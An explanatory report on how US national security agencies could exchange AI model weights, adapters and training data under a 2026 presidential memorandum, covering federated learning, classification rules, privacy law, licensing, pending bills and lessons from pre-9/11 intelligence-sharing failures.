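# Exchanging AI model weights and data between national security agencies

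## What agencies would exchange, and how

In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Donald Trump directed four senior officials to start "joint AI data and model exchanges, accessible across multiple enclaves" within 120 days. In a joint exchange, several agencies share AI models and datasets with each other. An enclave is a network or computing environment run under one set of security rules.

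The US government has published little about these exchanges, but how developers build AI models and how the United States divides up its secrets determine much of what an exchange could contain and what each kind of sharing reveals.

### The agencies

One of the four officials is the Director of National Intelligence, whose office (ODNI) coordinates the US intelligence agencies. The Secretary of War heads the department long called the Department of Defense. The Secretary of Energy oversees the national laboratories, including the three that work on nuclear weapons. The fourth official is the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and helps protect those of the US government.

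The NSA's director is also the "National Manager" for national security systems. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Defends America’s Warfighters and Intelligence Officers* (2026) describes these as the computer systems that process classified information or support military and intelligence missions. Under the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026), the National Manager works through an interagency committee to set the requirements for cross-domain systems, which inspect files and pass them between networks of different classification. An exchange that reaches several enclaves will probably depend on cross-domain systems.

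The AI memorandum was also addressed to the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) and the Department of Homeland Security. It does not assign them to start the exchanges, but they are likely suppliers and users. The CIA already provides commercial cloud computing as a "Service of Common Concern", a service that one agency runs for others.

### Weights, adapters and data

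AI models now in wide use consist mostly of numbers, called weights or parameters. A fairly short program combines these numbers with an input, such as a sentence, to produce an output, such as its translation. During training, a computer runs the model on many examples (the training data), measures how far each output is from the desired one, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. The trained weights are saved in a file, and anyone who has it can run, copy and alter the model without further help from its maker.

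Training a large model from scratch is expensive, so an agency will usually fine-tune a general model, which means continuing its training on a smaller, specialised dataset. Suppose the NSA has fine-tuned a model on intercepted calls to translate a poorly documented dialect, and the FBI needs the same ability for an investigation. The NSA could hand over several things.

The most complete thing the NSA could give the FBI is the model's full set of weights, which would let the FBI run the translator on its own computers without any connection to the NSA. A model with 70 billion weights, stored at 2 bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes (GB). That is 1,120 gigabits, which a line carrying 1 gigabit per second would transfer in about 19 minutes. *From Pilots to Production* (Kotevska, Carlson and colleagues, 2026), an account of joint model training by staff of US national laboratories and their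 partners, puts a model of this size at about 130 GB. It lists this as the size at 32-bit precision, but 32-bit weights take 4 bytes each, which would make the file 280 GB. The 130 GB figure fits 2 bytes per weight.

Ordinary fine-tuning changes all the weights, so each specialised version is as large as the original. An adapter avoids this by specialising the model with a small set of extra weights while the original weights stay fixed. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced the most common type. Most of a language model's weights sit in large rectangular tables, or matrices. LoRA leaves such a matrix, W₀, unchanged and adds to it the product of two thin matrices, B and A, so that the model computes with W₀ + BA. If W₀ has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, it contains about 67 million numbers. With a "rank" of 16, B is 8,192 by 16 and A is 16 by 8,192, so together they contain 262,144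 numbers, 1/256 as many as W₀.

An adapter saves more space when it modifies only some of the matrices. For GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights, Hu and colleagues used a rank of 4 on two kinds of matrix and cut the file for each specialised version from 350 GB to 35 MB. A hundred such versions and one copy of the original take up about 354 GB, compared with 35,000 GB for a hundred fully fine-tuned models. In their tests, the adapted models did about as well as or better than fully fine-tuned ones.

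An adapter is useless without the model it was made for, so the FBI would need the same base model as the NSA. But the agencies rely on models and computing that private companies built and own, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* notes. In May 2026, the Department of War announced agreements with eight AI companies to deploy their products on its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*. An agency that specialises one of these products may have no weights of its own to pass on, and its adapter will work only where the company has installed the same version. Models with openly published weights are easier to exchange, and so are datasets.

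If the NSA shared the training data itself, the FBI could train a model of its own choosing and see exactly what went into it, but the FBI would also receive the intercepted calls. Test data are examples with known right answers that an agency keeps out of training and uses to measure how well a model works. The FBI could repeat the NSA's measurements with the NSA's test set, and use its own recordings to find out whether the translator works on the speech in its own cases. Test data lose their value once they get into training data, because a model can then score well by having seen the answers.

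### Copying, hosting and training together

Copying the weights is the simplest way to share a model. The receiving agency can use the model on an isolated network, and the supplying agency never learns what questions it is asked. But the supplying agency gives up control, because it cannot reliably recall the file, and when it corrects a fault it has to send the correction to every holder and trust them to install it. Even if it sends only an adapter, anyone with the matching base model can still run the full specialised version.

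With hosted access, one agency keeps the weights on its own computers and lets others send queries over a network. The FBI's linguists would submit recordings or transcripts and get translations back. The NSA could limit who connects, keep a log, update the model once for everybody and cut off a user. But the FBI would depend on the NSA's computers staying available, and the NSA would see from the queries what the FBI was investigating. The host and the user also need a permitted connection between their enclaves, which an isolated network may lack.

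Federated learning lets agencies train one model together while each keeps its data at home. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, devised it for mobile phones, and three US nuclear weapons laboratories have since tried it in a pilot described in Sandia Lab News' *Three national security laboratories, one AI model*. Training runs in rounds. A central server sends the current weights to every site, each site trains them further on its own data and sends back the result, and the server takes a weighted average:

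w = (n₁/n)·w₁ + (n₂/n)·w₂ + … + (n_K/n)·w_K

w₁ stands for the weights that site 1 returns, n₁ for the number of training examples it holds, and n for the total across all K sites. If three agencies hold 600,000, 300,000 and 100,000 examples, and return values of 0.50, 0.20 and −0.10 for one weight, its new value is 0.6 × 0.50 + 0.3 × 0.20 + 0.1 × (−0.10) = 0.35. The agency with the smallest collection has the least influence on the result, which is a drawback if it holds rare data that the others lack.

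The sites also have to start from the same weights. McMahan and colleagues trained pairs of small models to read handwritten digits, each on its own 600 images, and then averaged each pair's weights. The averaged model was bad when the pair had started from different random weights, but when both had started from the same ones, it made smaller errors on the full set of training images than either original model. Agencies that want to train together must therefore agree on a base model first.

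In a federated arrangement, each agency holds its own data and, normally, a copy of the joint model. The server's operator also holds the joint model and, without extra protection, can see the weights each agency returns. Those weights can reveal something about the data behind them. McMahan and colleagues observe that an update cannot contain more information than the data it came from and will usually contain much less. That limit does not rule out the leak of a single sensitive sentence. Kotevska and colleagues treat updates, performance figures and model outputs as possible leaks.

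Federated training also moves far more data than sending a single copy of the model. If a site downloads and uploads 140 GB in each of eight rounds, the 1-gigabit line is busy for about five hours. For a model with a trillion weights, the same schedule takes about three days. Kotevska and colleagues consider exchanging full weights impractical at that scale and expect sites to send adapters or other partial updates. *Federated LoRA Fine-Tuning for LLMs via Collaborative Alignment* (2026) reports that researchers already combine federated training with adapters. However, averaging the B matrices and the A matrices separately does not give the average of their products, so the server's result can differ from the true average of the sites' updates.

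A single joint model is a harder problem when some participants may not see all the data. *Federated Forensics* (Withanage, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem for police forces in different jurisdictions. With one server and one model, the only way to keep restricted material from a foreign force is to leave it out of training, which also denies the benefit to the force that may lawfully use it. The paper's design adds a second server at the border, which can use an update locally without sending it abroad. In a prototype that sorted malicious software into families, the second server stopped every restricted update from crossing the border. Accuracy on the restricted families inside the jurisdiction was 93.0%, compared with 0% when the material was left out and 97.4% when the restriction was ignored. This was one controlled experiment on malware, but its setup closely resembles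 the situation of agencies with different permissions.

### Levels, compartments and need-to-know

US classification has three levels, restated in President Barack Obama's *Executive Order 13526* (2009). The level depends on the harm that officials could reasonably expect from disclosure: damage to national security for Confidential, serious damage for Secret, and exceptionally grave damage for Top Secret. To see a classified document, a person needs an official finding of eligibility (a clearance), a signed nondisclosure agreement and a "need to know", meaning a determination that they need that specific information for a lawful and authorised government task.

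Compartments add another barrier. A compartment is a category of classified information open only to people specifically admitted to it, whatever their clearance. Most compartmented intelligence is called Sensitive Compartmented Information (SCI), while "special access programs" similarly restrict other secrets, mostly military ones. Under ODNI's *ICD 906 Controlled Access Programs*, officials may create such a program for intelligence when ordinary classification cannot protect the information or when a statute requires it. Some of these programs are unacknowledged. An exchange whose catalogue is open to every Top Secret user could not simply list a model trained inside one of them, because the entry might reveal that the program exists.

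Agencies build these distinctions into their computer systems as separate enclaves. The White House memorandum on national security systems refers to separate Unclassified, Secret and Top Secret/SCI systems, and orders a report on cloud computing that distinguishes between Top Secret work without compartments, work with SCI, and work in controlled or special access programs. Two networks at the same level may still be separate enclaves if different agencies run them under different rules. Our imaginary translator might run on an NSA network at Top Secret/SCI, while the FBI's investigators do most of their work at Secret.

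### The case for sharing

One argument for sharing is that it saves money by avoiding duplicate work. Without sharing, five agencies that need a translation model for the same dialect would each have to gather recordings, fine-tune a model and test it. The White House memorandum on AI tells agencies to make technologies that they customise or develop available, where possible, across the national security enterprise, which covers the Department of War, the intelligence agencies and other bodies with a national security role. The memorandum doesn't estimate the savings, and they will shrink if every receiving agency has to rebuild or retest what it gets.

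Pooling rare data is a stronger argument for exchange, because money cannot always buy such data. One agency may have forty hours of the dialect and another sixty, from different regions. Kotevska and colleagues report an experiment in which four Department of Energy supercomputers jointly fine-tuned a 7-billion-weight model on chemistry questions. The model's error measure on test questions fell from 1.39 to 0.37 over eight rounds, and the joint model beat the one that each facility trained alone. Each facility had been given different kinds of chemistry task, which probably made the joint model's advantage larger than it would be among agencies with overlapping collections. A joint model that beats each site's own model can still fall short of one trained on all the data in one place. Withanage and colleagues cite a medical project in which ten institutions' joint models reached 99% of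 the performance of a centrally trained one.

Pooling data is also difficult because two agencies may use the same label for different things. For example, "confirmed" may mean one source in one collection and three in the other. Kotevska and colleagues warn that a shared format does not guarantee a shared meaning. A model trained on both collections will absorb the inconsistency, with no warning to its users.

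Common tools would let analysts in different agencies compare results, and would spread both corrections and faults quickly. If every agency uses the same translation model and it reverses the meaning of an idiom, a second agency's translation would contain the same error as the first.

### Access, provenance and assurance

Access is harder to settle for a model than for a document. An official can black out a compartmented paragraph and release the rest of a report, but can't redact a model's weights in the same way, because training on one intercepted call may shift millions of numbers that also encode ordinary grammar. So the agencies must decide who may hold the weights, who may only send queries, and whether someone outside a compartment may use a model trained on its contents. The last decision depends partly on how much compartmented information a user could extract from the model.

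A receiving agency also needs to know a model's provenance, meaning its documented origin and every change made to it, because the weights contain no readable record of this history. The FBI would want to know which base model the NSA started with, which recordings it added, who altered the weights afterwards, and whether the file that arrived is the file the NSA sent. Even an exact copy can be flawed if somebody planted misleading examples in the training data before the NSA fine-tuned the model.

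Agencies would also exchange assurance, meaning grounds for relying on the model in a particular job. The NSA may have tested its translation model on clear telephone calls and accepted it for sorting large volumes of traffic, where a missed word matters little. The FBI might want it for a noisy recording on which an arrest depends. It could accept the NSA's tests as they stand and save months, or repeat them all and lose much of the benefit of sharing. It would most likely accept some and add its own, so it would need to know what the NSA tested, on which version, and for what use.

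## What the law requires and forbids

Before the NSA could give its translation model to the FBI, lawyers at both agencies would have to check the transfer against several layers of rules. Acts of Congress rank highest, and a president cannot set them aside. Presidential orders and memoranda come next, then directives from the Director of National Intelligence (DNI) to the intelligence agencies, and then guidance from government lawyers. Since December 2025, Congress and the President have told agencies to share AI models. Older rules on secrets and Americans' privacy, written for documents and databases, restrict what they can share.

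### The presidential order

Section 4(f) of the White House memorandum on AI, a single sentence, requires four officials to "initiate" joint exchanges within 120 days. Trump signed the memorandum on 5 June 2026, so the deadline was 3 October. The officials only had to start the exchanges by then, and the memorandum does not require them to announce it, so they could have met the deadline without the public knowing.

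The exchanges must serve "mission applications common to the national security enterprise". Translation clearly qualifies, but a model for one agency's single operation probably does not. The officials must also act "consistent with applicable authorities", and the memorandum's closing section does not change any agency's legal powers. The memorandum therefore gives agencies a reason to share, but does not permit them to share anything that another rule protects.

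Section 2(b) gives priority to commercial and open-source models. Agencies may customise models or build their own where security or the mission makes a commercial product unsuitable. The memorandum's general duty to share covers these customised and agency-built models, such as the NSA's fine-tuned translator.

An exchange also needs common rules, and the memorandum orders several sets of them:

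| Section | Who is responsible | What they must produce | Due in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3(c) | Committee on National Security Systems, White House budget director | Policy for governing AI in national security systems | 3 September |
| 3(d) | Not named | Classified annex on sensitive issues | 3 September |
| 4(f) | DNI, Secretaries of War and Energy, NSA director | Start of the joint exchanges | 3 October |
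| 5(e) | DNI, Secretary of War, NSA director | Strategy for AI risk management and assurance, with baseline security practices | 3 October |
| 5(f) | Secretary of War (through the NSA director), DNI | Standard methods for testing and verifying AI | 3 October |

Drafts of the baseline security practices and testing methods were due for White House review on the same day as the exchanges, so the four officials could start exchanging models before the common rules were final. Homeland Security helps with the security strategy, though it is not one of the four. Conclusions drawn from the public texts are tentative, because the classified annex may already cover matters that those texts leave open.

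### What Congress requires

Congress had put a duty to promote sharing into law six months earlier, in the annual defence authorisation act of 18 December 2025. The text is in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6602* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI laws. The intelligence community's chief information officer has one year to identify commonly used AI systems that other agencies could re-use "without significant modification". The chief AI officer of each intelligence agency must then adopt a policy to promote sharing the custom code and other key components of those systems, "including models and model weights, whether agency-developed or procured".

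Section 6602 is more specific than the presidential memorandum, which never mentions weights. It requires an agency to adopt a policy that promotes sharing, but the agency could do that without handing over any particular model. The policy need only promote sharing "to the extent practical", and only as far as the protection of intelligence sources and methods allows. That last exception could be broad, because even knowing that the NSA has enough recordings of a rare dialect to train a translator might reveal where it can listen.

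Section 6602 also covers fewer parts of the government than the memorandum. It applies to the eighteen members of the intelligence community, and only the intelligence elements of the FBI and the Department of Energy are members, so an FBI criminal investigator or a weapons designer at a national laboratory may not be covered. Section 6602's sharing clause does not mention training or test data, whereas the memorandum orders exchanges of both data and models.

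Section 3334m of title 50 of the US Code, a separate provision, covers record-keeping. According to the text in PolicyRisk's *Additional Responsibilities of Director of National Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Policies*, the DNI must set minimum guidelines for monitoring models, retraining or retiring them, and documenting them for auditors. Agencies need guidelines for tracking which other systems depend on a model, so they know what retraining it will affect. They also need documentation for third-party products and synthetic training data. Section 6603 of the 2025 act extended these policies to public models hosted in classified environments and added testing standards.

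The DNI must also give guidance on models that a third party has trained and an agency intends to modify. It is unclear whether this would cover an FBI team that fine-tuned the NSA's translator on FBI recordings, because section 3334m does not define "third party" and another agency may not count as one.

### ODNI's directive on AI

ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), usually known as Intelligence Community Directive (ICD) 505, turns some of these duties into procedures. It requires agencies to track the provenance of their AI for as long as they use it and to enter each model in a central register that staff across the intelligence community can search. The directive allows separate registers for entries that are exempt from discovery. These registers could hold models from unacknowledged programs.

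The directive also covers the reuse of models by other agencies. A receiving agency must have its own process for approving a model and checking that it suits the intended job, so the NSA's approval could inform the FBI's decision but not replace it. If an agency expects to change a model in a way that could seriously harm another agency's work, it must give the intelligence community's chief AI officer at least 30 days' notice. That could give the FBI a month to test a retrained translator before relying on it in a case.

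ICD 505 binds only the intelligence community, and it exempts AI that a parent department provides for non-intelligence work outside the community's networks. An exchange that includes the whole Department of War would need equivalent rules from another source.

The legal basis of ICD 505 has also become less certain. Avril Haines, President Joe Biden's DNI, signed it on 17 January 2025, and it takes its minimum risk practices from Biden's National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25). Trump's memorandum rescinded NSM-25 "and associated guidance". ICD 505 probably remains in force, because it also rests on statutes and an older executive order, and Trump's memorandum does not name it. But with NSM-25 rescinded, two agencies may now disagree about which of the risk practices still apply.

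### Classified training data

A model can retain secrets from its training data, so ODNI's directive requires each agency to decide whether a model that has had contact with classified data could realistically "reveal or recreate" any of it. If not, staff classify its outputs as they would similar material made without AI. If so, every output by default takes the highest classification and the most restrictive control markings of anything the model has been exposed to. Staff may depart from this default where existing classification guidance supports it. The computers that run the model must also be approved for whatever it could reveal.

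Suppose the NSA trained its translation model on 50,000 Secret transcripts and 20 from a Top Secret compartment. If the model might reveal any of the 20, every translation would by default be marked Top Secret with the compartment's label, even a translation of a restaurant booking. FBI investigators on a Secret network could neither run the model nor receive its translations. The 20 transcripts are 0.04% of the data, and retraining without them would probably reduce accuracy only slightly. An agency that hopes to share a model widely should sort its training data by classification before training.

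A model can be sensitive even after secret data is removed, because the directive also considers the capabilities the model reveals. A translation model trained only on public broadcasts could still be sensitive if it showed an adversary which dialect the NSA cares about.

The directive calls for a yes-or-no decision about something that is a matter of degree. The intelligence community's chief AI officer must develop best practices to cover the details, and must also reconcile agencies' answers when they differ. Disagreements seem likely. The NSA might conclude that its model cannot reveal a CIA report in the training data, while the CIA, which has a source to protect, concludes that it can.

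The CIA may have a formal say through originator control, the rule that the agency that produced information must agree before another agency passes it on. Under President Obama's executive order on classification, an agency may normally pass classified information it has received to another agency whose staff meet the access requirements, but it needs the originator's consent if the originator has marked the information as requiring prior permission.

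If the NSA's training data included such reports from four agencies, and the model could reveal them, the NSA might need consent from all four before sharing the model's weights, and any of them could refuse. The translations could also inherit the marking, in which case the FBI would need permission before forwarding one to a prosecutor.

It is also unclear whether an agency that lets the NSA train a model on its report has agreed to let the NSA share that model. Neither the executive order nor ICD 505 settles this. The NSA could avoid a dispute by asking for both permissions before training, when it is still easy to leave out a report.

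Another ODNI directive, ICD 501, favours sharing. It distinguishes discovering that information exists from obtaining its content, and it gives agencies a "responsibility to provide" what they hold. ICD 505 applies that principle to the data that agencies let AI use and to AI outputs, but does not explicitly extend it to weights. An agency that wanted another's model could therefore cite ICD 501 in support of its request, but the directive does not clearly entitle it to the model.

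The Department of Energy's information on nuclear weapons design falls under its own statute, the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. A presidential memorandum cannot waive the statute's access rules, so a model trained on this information will need a separate legal review even if every recipient holds a Top Secret clearance.

### Information about Americans

Privacy rules apply even when everyone involved has the right clearance. Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan issued in 1981, lets intelligence agencies collect, keep and pass on information about "United States persons" only under procedures that the Attorney General has approved. The term covers citizens, permanent residents, and most American companies and associations. Each agency has its own procedures, known as its Attorney General guidelines. The NSA's guidelines would probably cover its dialect recordings, because some of the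 foreigners it listens to will have called relatives in the United States.

*The Collection Fallacy* (2026), Tal Feldman's comment in a national security law journal, uses the Department of Defense's guidelines as its example. The guidelines allow an agency to keep unevaluated information about US persons for at most five years. The agency may generally share it only with people who need it and have the right training. For a large volume of unevaluated information, senior leaders must certify that a smaller amount would not be enough. Analysts who search the information must have a mission-related reason, keep the search narrow and write down a justification.

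Two statutes add limits. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) governs electronic surveillance that involves US persons or domestic communications, and requires court approval and "minimisation procedures" that restrict what agencies may acquire, keep and pass on. The Privacy Act of 1974 covers federal records that officials can look up by a person's name, and gives people the right to see and correct them. Feldman notes that both statutes allow people to sue, which Executive Order 12333 does not.

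### The interim guidance on foundation models

In late 2024, government lawyers first tried to apply these rules to foundation models, which are trained on broad data and usable for many tasks. The text is in AGORA's *Common Intelligence Community Interim Guidance* (2024). AGORA lists the guidance as proposed, but Feldman argues that ODNI guidance is nearly mandatory in practice.

Under the guidance, an agency "acquires" a model when it hosts the model or uses it on terms not open to the general public. Acquiring a model does not generally count as collecting its training data. Exceptions depend on the facts, in particular whether the agency can retrieve the data in its original form and has the authority and intention to do so.

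An agency that fine-tunes a model on information covered by its Attorney General guidelines must follow those guidelines, including the applicable rules on use, querying, retention and dissemination. If the information came from FISA surveillance, the agency must coordinate with the Department of Justice and ODNI before fine-tuning.

The rules on prompts (a user's questions or instructions to a model) would directly affect a receiving agency. If a model's answer contains information that the agency does not already hold, and the agency saves or uses that information, the guidance presumes that the agency has collected it. For example, if the FBI asked a shared model about a suspect and saved a phone number that the model produced from an NSA intercept, the FBI would probably have collected the number, regardless of the legal status of the model's transfer.

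The guidance's last passage, the most important for an exchange, states that the guidance does not "address or authorize" giving another agency access to a foundation model that an intelligence agency has trained, modified or augmented with information it collected. Any proposal to do so, whether through hosted access or copying, needs separate legal consideration.

The guidance's passage on sharing also covers adapters. The guidance defines modification as changing a model's weights and augmentation as extending the model without changing them. An adapter adds new weights and leaves the old ones alone, so it could fall under either definition, but the passage covers both. It does not cover models that agencies have trained only on other material, such as public manuals, so these are the easiest models to exchange first.

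The guidance therefore neither resolved nor prohibited the kind of sharing that Trump ordered in June 2026. The separate consideration may since have taken place in secret. The lawyers planned to review the guidance every six months, but as of Feldman's 2026 comment they had published no revision. The guidance relies partly on the framework that accompanied NSM-25, and officials could argue that Trump rescinded it as "associated guidance". Even then, the Attorney General guidelines and the statutes behind it would still apply.

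### Do the weights carry the data with them?

Feldman agrees with the guidance that buying a commercial model is not collection. The agency receives a finished model, usually a black box, and cannot inspect the text it was trained on. He objects to the rules on fine-tuning because he thinks they treat a model like a database. Someone can find and delete a record in a database, but training changes a model's weights and leaves no stored copy of each document to find.

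Feldman argues that this creates several practical problems. If one document in the training data reaches its five-year limit, the agency may have to discard the whole model, because it cannot reliably remove that document's influence without full retraining. To use the model, a person might need permission to see all the training data, even if the model never reveals any of it. And an agency that may send only what is necessary cannot send just part of a model. He expects agencies to respond by buying commercial systems that they cannot properly inspect, or by connecting a model to a searchable database instead of fine-tuning it.

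His position on acquisition is convincing for commercial models. Agencies generally treat information as collected when they receive it, and a company that supplies a chatbot does not supply its training text. A transfer between agencies is a harder case because the FBI would know that the translation model was trained on intercepted calls, could try to extract them, and might have a lawful reason to want them. The answer would then depend heavily on the FBI's intentions, which can change after it receives the file.

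Feldman's claim about storage also needs qualifying. He accepts that models sometimes memorise and repeat training data, as experiments have demonstrated, but he considers the risk manageable. The safeguards he lists are adding random noise during training, filtering outputs, testing the model for leaks and logging its use. Filters and logs work when the NSA hosts the model, but they do much less once the FBI has the weights and can run the model without them. Noise added during training stays with the weights, and the NSA can use a leak test to decide whether to send the weights.

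For the same reason, his proposal that legal duties "should attach to what the user sees" works better for hosted access than for copied weights. A person with the weights can try millions of times to extract text that an ordinary user would never see.

The retention problem is Feldman's strongest point, and exchange makes it worse, because if the NSA has to withdraw a model over one expired document, every agency with a copy has to stop using it too. But the guidance permits fine-tuning on covered information for an authorised purpose, once the agency has determined that it complies with the rules, so Feldman goes too far in concluding that agencies "will be unable to train or fine-tune models internally". He predicts that cautious lawyers will say no, but he gives no example of an agency that dropped a model for this reason. An agency could also remove information about US persons before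 training, although it would probably miss some.

None of the published texts directly specifies whether the NSA, by sending model weights to the FBI, is also disseminating the intercepted calls used to train the model. If every restriction on the training data always applied to the weights, few models trained on intelligence could move between agencies, since hardly anyone needs to know everything in a large training set. Without any such restrictions on weights, though, an agency could pass on a memorised phone call that it had no right to send as a transcript.

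The most sensible test is what a skilled recipient could recover from the model. ICD 505 already uses a similar test for classified data. The directive doesn't extend that test to the Attorney General guidelines, but agencies could use it for both the directive and the guidelines, and so assess each model only once. They would still have to decide how much effort to assume the recipient would make, and how much risk of recovery to accept.

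Federated learning makes legal review harder because it involves many transfers. If three agencies train together for eight rounds, they send 24 sets of updated weights to the server before they have a finished model. Lawyers cannot realistically review each update, so they would have to approve the training process in advance, including the limits on what an update may reveal.

### Companies' licences

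An agency may be allowed to share its data but not the model. Section 6602 covers models that agencies buy, but it does not override licences they have already signed. If the NSA's contract allows only the NSA to run a company's base model, the FBI will need its own licence before it can use even an adapter for that model.

The remedy in section 6602 applies mainly to future purchases. The intelligence community's chief information officer must supply model contract terms that cover data rights, reduce dependence on proprietary information and favour interoperable products. Agency heads must consider these terms but don't have to use them. A company might refuse them or charge more, especially if one shared licence would replace several separate sales.

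The White House memorandum requires that no company be able to disable or materially change a system that personnel depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, though waivers of up to a year are possible. The Council on Foreign Relations assessment links these terms to the Pentagon's dispute with the AI company Anthropic over contractual limits on use. The terms could help a receiving agency that fears losing a model in the middle of an operation, but they do not give it a right to copy another agency's licensed weights.

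Some models are unsuitable whatever their licence. Section 6604 of the 2025 act (reprinted with section 3334m by PolicyRisk) requires standards for removing the Chinese company DeepSeek's application, and any successor application or service, from the intelligence agencies' national security systems, with exceptions for national security and research. The definition of what must be removed does not mention weights, so an agency that received an adapter for one of DeepSeek's openly published models would need legal advice before loading it. This is another reason to record the base model of everything in the exchange.

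### Criticism of the memorandum

Four days after Trump signed the memorandum, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy advocacy group, objected to it in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). EPIC focuses on the loss of NSM-25 and its framework. The framework had prohibited certain uses of AI, listed high-impact uses that needed extra scrutiny, and set minimum practices for managing risk. In EPIC's view, the new memorandum promises to respect rights but gives agencies little guidance on how to do so. EPIC also objects to the memorandum's references to the privacy of "American citizens", because constitutional and privacy protections cover many noncitizens.

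The Council on Foreign Relations assessment is less critical of the text. In it, Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, finds more continuity than change in policy and supports the emphasis on human responsibility. His main doubt is whether the administration will follow the text, since accountability depends on officials who respect institutional checks. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, sees the text as an attempt to adopt AI quickly while building the means to trust it. He warns that the value of a standard depends on how well compliance can be verified.

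EPIC's point about the missing framework matters most for the exchanges. Two agencies that share a model need the same list of forbidden uses, or the receiving agency may use it in ways the supplying agency is not allowed to. The policy required by section 3(c) could supply a new list, and its deadline had not passed when EPIC wrote. The wording about citizens matters less because the memorandum does not amend Executive Order 12333, so the Attorney General guidelines still protect permanent residents. But there is a real danger that staff who read only the memorandum will remove citizens' data from training sets but leave in permanent residents' data.

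### Bills in Congress

Nguyen wants Congress to write the memorandum's main elements into law. The House Intelligence Committee had already tried to settle one of the underlying questions, the use of classified information to train AI. Section 408 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (H.R. 5167, 2025) would have given the President 180 days to issue common policies on such training. The policies were to make as much data usable as possible, including data at the most sensitive levels, while complying with existing law and protecting the data.

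Common policies would have helped an exchange, because a receiving agency would have known which rules the supplying agency had followed. The instruction to maximise the data might have hindered one, because under ICD 505 fewer people can use a model the more compartmented material it is trained on.

The bill stalled. A copy of Congress Docket's tracker page, *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025), saved in June 2026 showed no action after 28 November 2025. Congress instead passed that year's intelligence provisions as part of the defence act. Sections 6602 to 6604 of that act include a DeepSeek ban, which the House bill also proposed, but contain no equivalent of section 408.

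The Senate Intelligence Committee approved its *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) by 14 votes to 3 in May 2026, according to the Office of Senator Warner's *Senate Intelligence Committee Passes the Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). Section 703 of the bill deals with "agentic" AI, meaning systems that choose and carry out actions themselves. The DNI would have a year to review how well the intelligence agencies' identity and access controls handle such systems. The DNI could not let any outside department or agency use intelligence information in an agentic system until the review was complete.

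This ban would not cover the NSA's translator, because it only produces text for a person to act on, but it would cover an assistant that read the translations, searched case files and opened new entries. The bill leaves unclear whether a department that contains an intelligence agency, such as the Department of War, counts as "external". That could determine whether part of the exchange has to wait up to a year.

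After the review, the DNI would have to consider requiring documentation from any agency that feeds intelligence into an agent. The documents would describe the agent's permissions, the other systems it can reach and its intended uses. Agencies would also notify each other of important changes to the agent or the data it relies on. Section 703 would create a process for tracking security incidents that involve AI in each intelligence agency, which could help the holders of a shared model learn of a compromise elsewhere.

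The committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) summarises other parts of the bill that would affect an exchange less directly. One provision would abolish the post of intelligence community chief data officer. Under ICD 505, that officer sets the standards for documenting training data, so somebody else would have to take over that work. Another provision would bar Homeland Security's intelligence office from collecting information on US persons, which could make it harder for the office to use shared models that might produce such information. A third would extend the DeepSeek ban to products from many other Chinese companies on US government lists.

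The House Intelligence Committee (2026) passed its own version on 20 July. The bill would establish a chief AI officer for the intelligence community, according to Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill* (2026). ODNI's directive already provides for that post, but a later DNI could abolish it by amending the directive.

As in 2025, the intelligence bill has been folded into the defence bill. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released negotiated text on 8 December 2026. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), dated the same day, includes an intelligence authorisation act as one of its nine divisions. Differences between the chambers remained, according to Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026). The committee versions from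 May and July have no legal force, and negotiators may have changed or dropped any of their AI provisions.

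## Past cases of sharing intelligence: failures and leaks

US agencies have shared reports, watch lists and software with each other for decades. Outsiders know about that sharing mostly from the inquiries and trials that follow a disaster. These cases are good evidence of how sharing fails, but they don't reliably show how often it fails, because successful sharing doesn't prompt an inquiry.

### The hijackers the CIA knew about

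In January 2000 the CIA watched al-Qaeda operatives meet in Kuala Lumpur. It knew that one of them, Khalid al Mihdhar, held a US visa, and in March a cable reported that another, Nawaf al Hazmi, had flown to Los Angeles. Neither man was added to the State Department's watch list until 24 August 2001. On 11 September they helped hijack the airliner that hit the Pentagon.

The 9/11 Commission, the independent panel that investigated the attacks, listed ten missed chances to disrupt the plot, and most of them involve these two men. The NSA missed an earlier chance. In late 1999 it analysed the communications of men it knew only as Khalid, Nawaf and Salem. A search of its own database would have produced Nawaf's full name, and the State Department could then have found his visa. But the NSA did not think it was its job to research identities unless an agency such as the CIA asked it to, and no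 agency asked it to identify these men.

Intelligence can go unshared even between colleagues who are friends. In January 2001 a source who worked for both the CIA and the FBI identified Khallad, an al-Qaeda figure who had helped direct the bombing of the American destroyer USS Cole, in a photograph from Kuala Lumpur. According to the 9/11 Commission, the CIA officer at the interviews usually did not translate them for the FBI agent beside him, who was a friend. The identification appeared only in internal CIA reports, and the agent had access only to the finished ones.

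On 11 June 2001 an FBI analyst, whom the Commission calls "Jane", showed three of the photographs to FBI agents in New York who were investigating the Cole bombing. The agents wanted to know why anyone had followed these men. Jane had found NSA reports linking Mihdhar to a suspected terrorist facility, but the reports carried a warning, similar to originator control, not to pass them to criminal investigators without permission from a Justice Department office. She did not tell the agents about the link. A CIA analyst in the room knew about Mihdhar's visa and Hazmi's flight, but nobody asked him about them. He later told investigators that he was not authorised to answer FBI questions about CIA information. Two days after the meeting Mihdhar received a new US visa.

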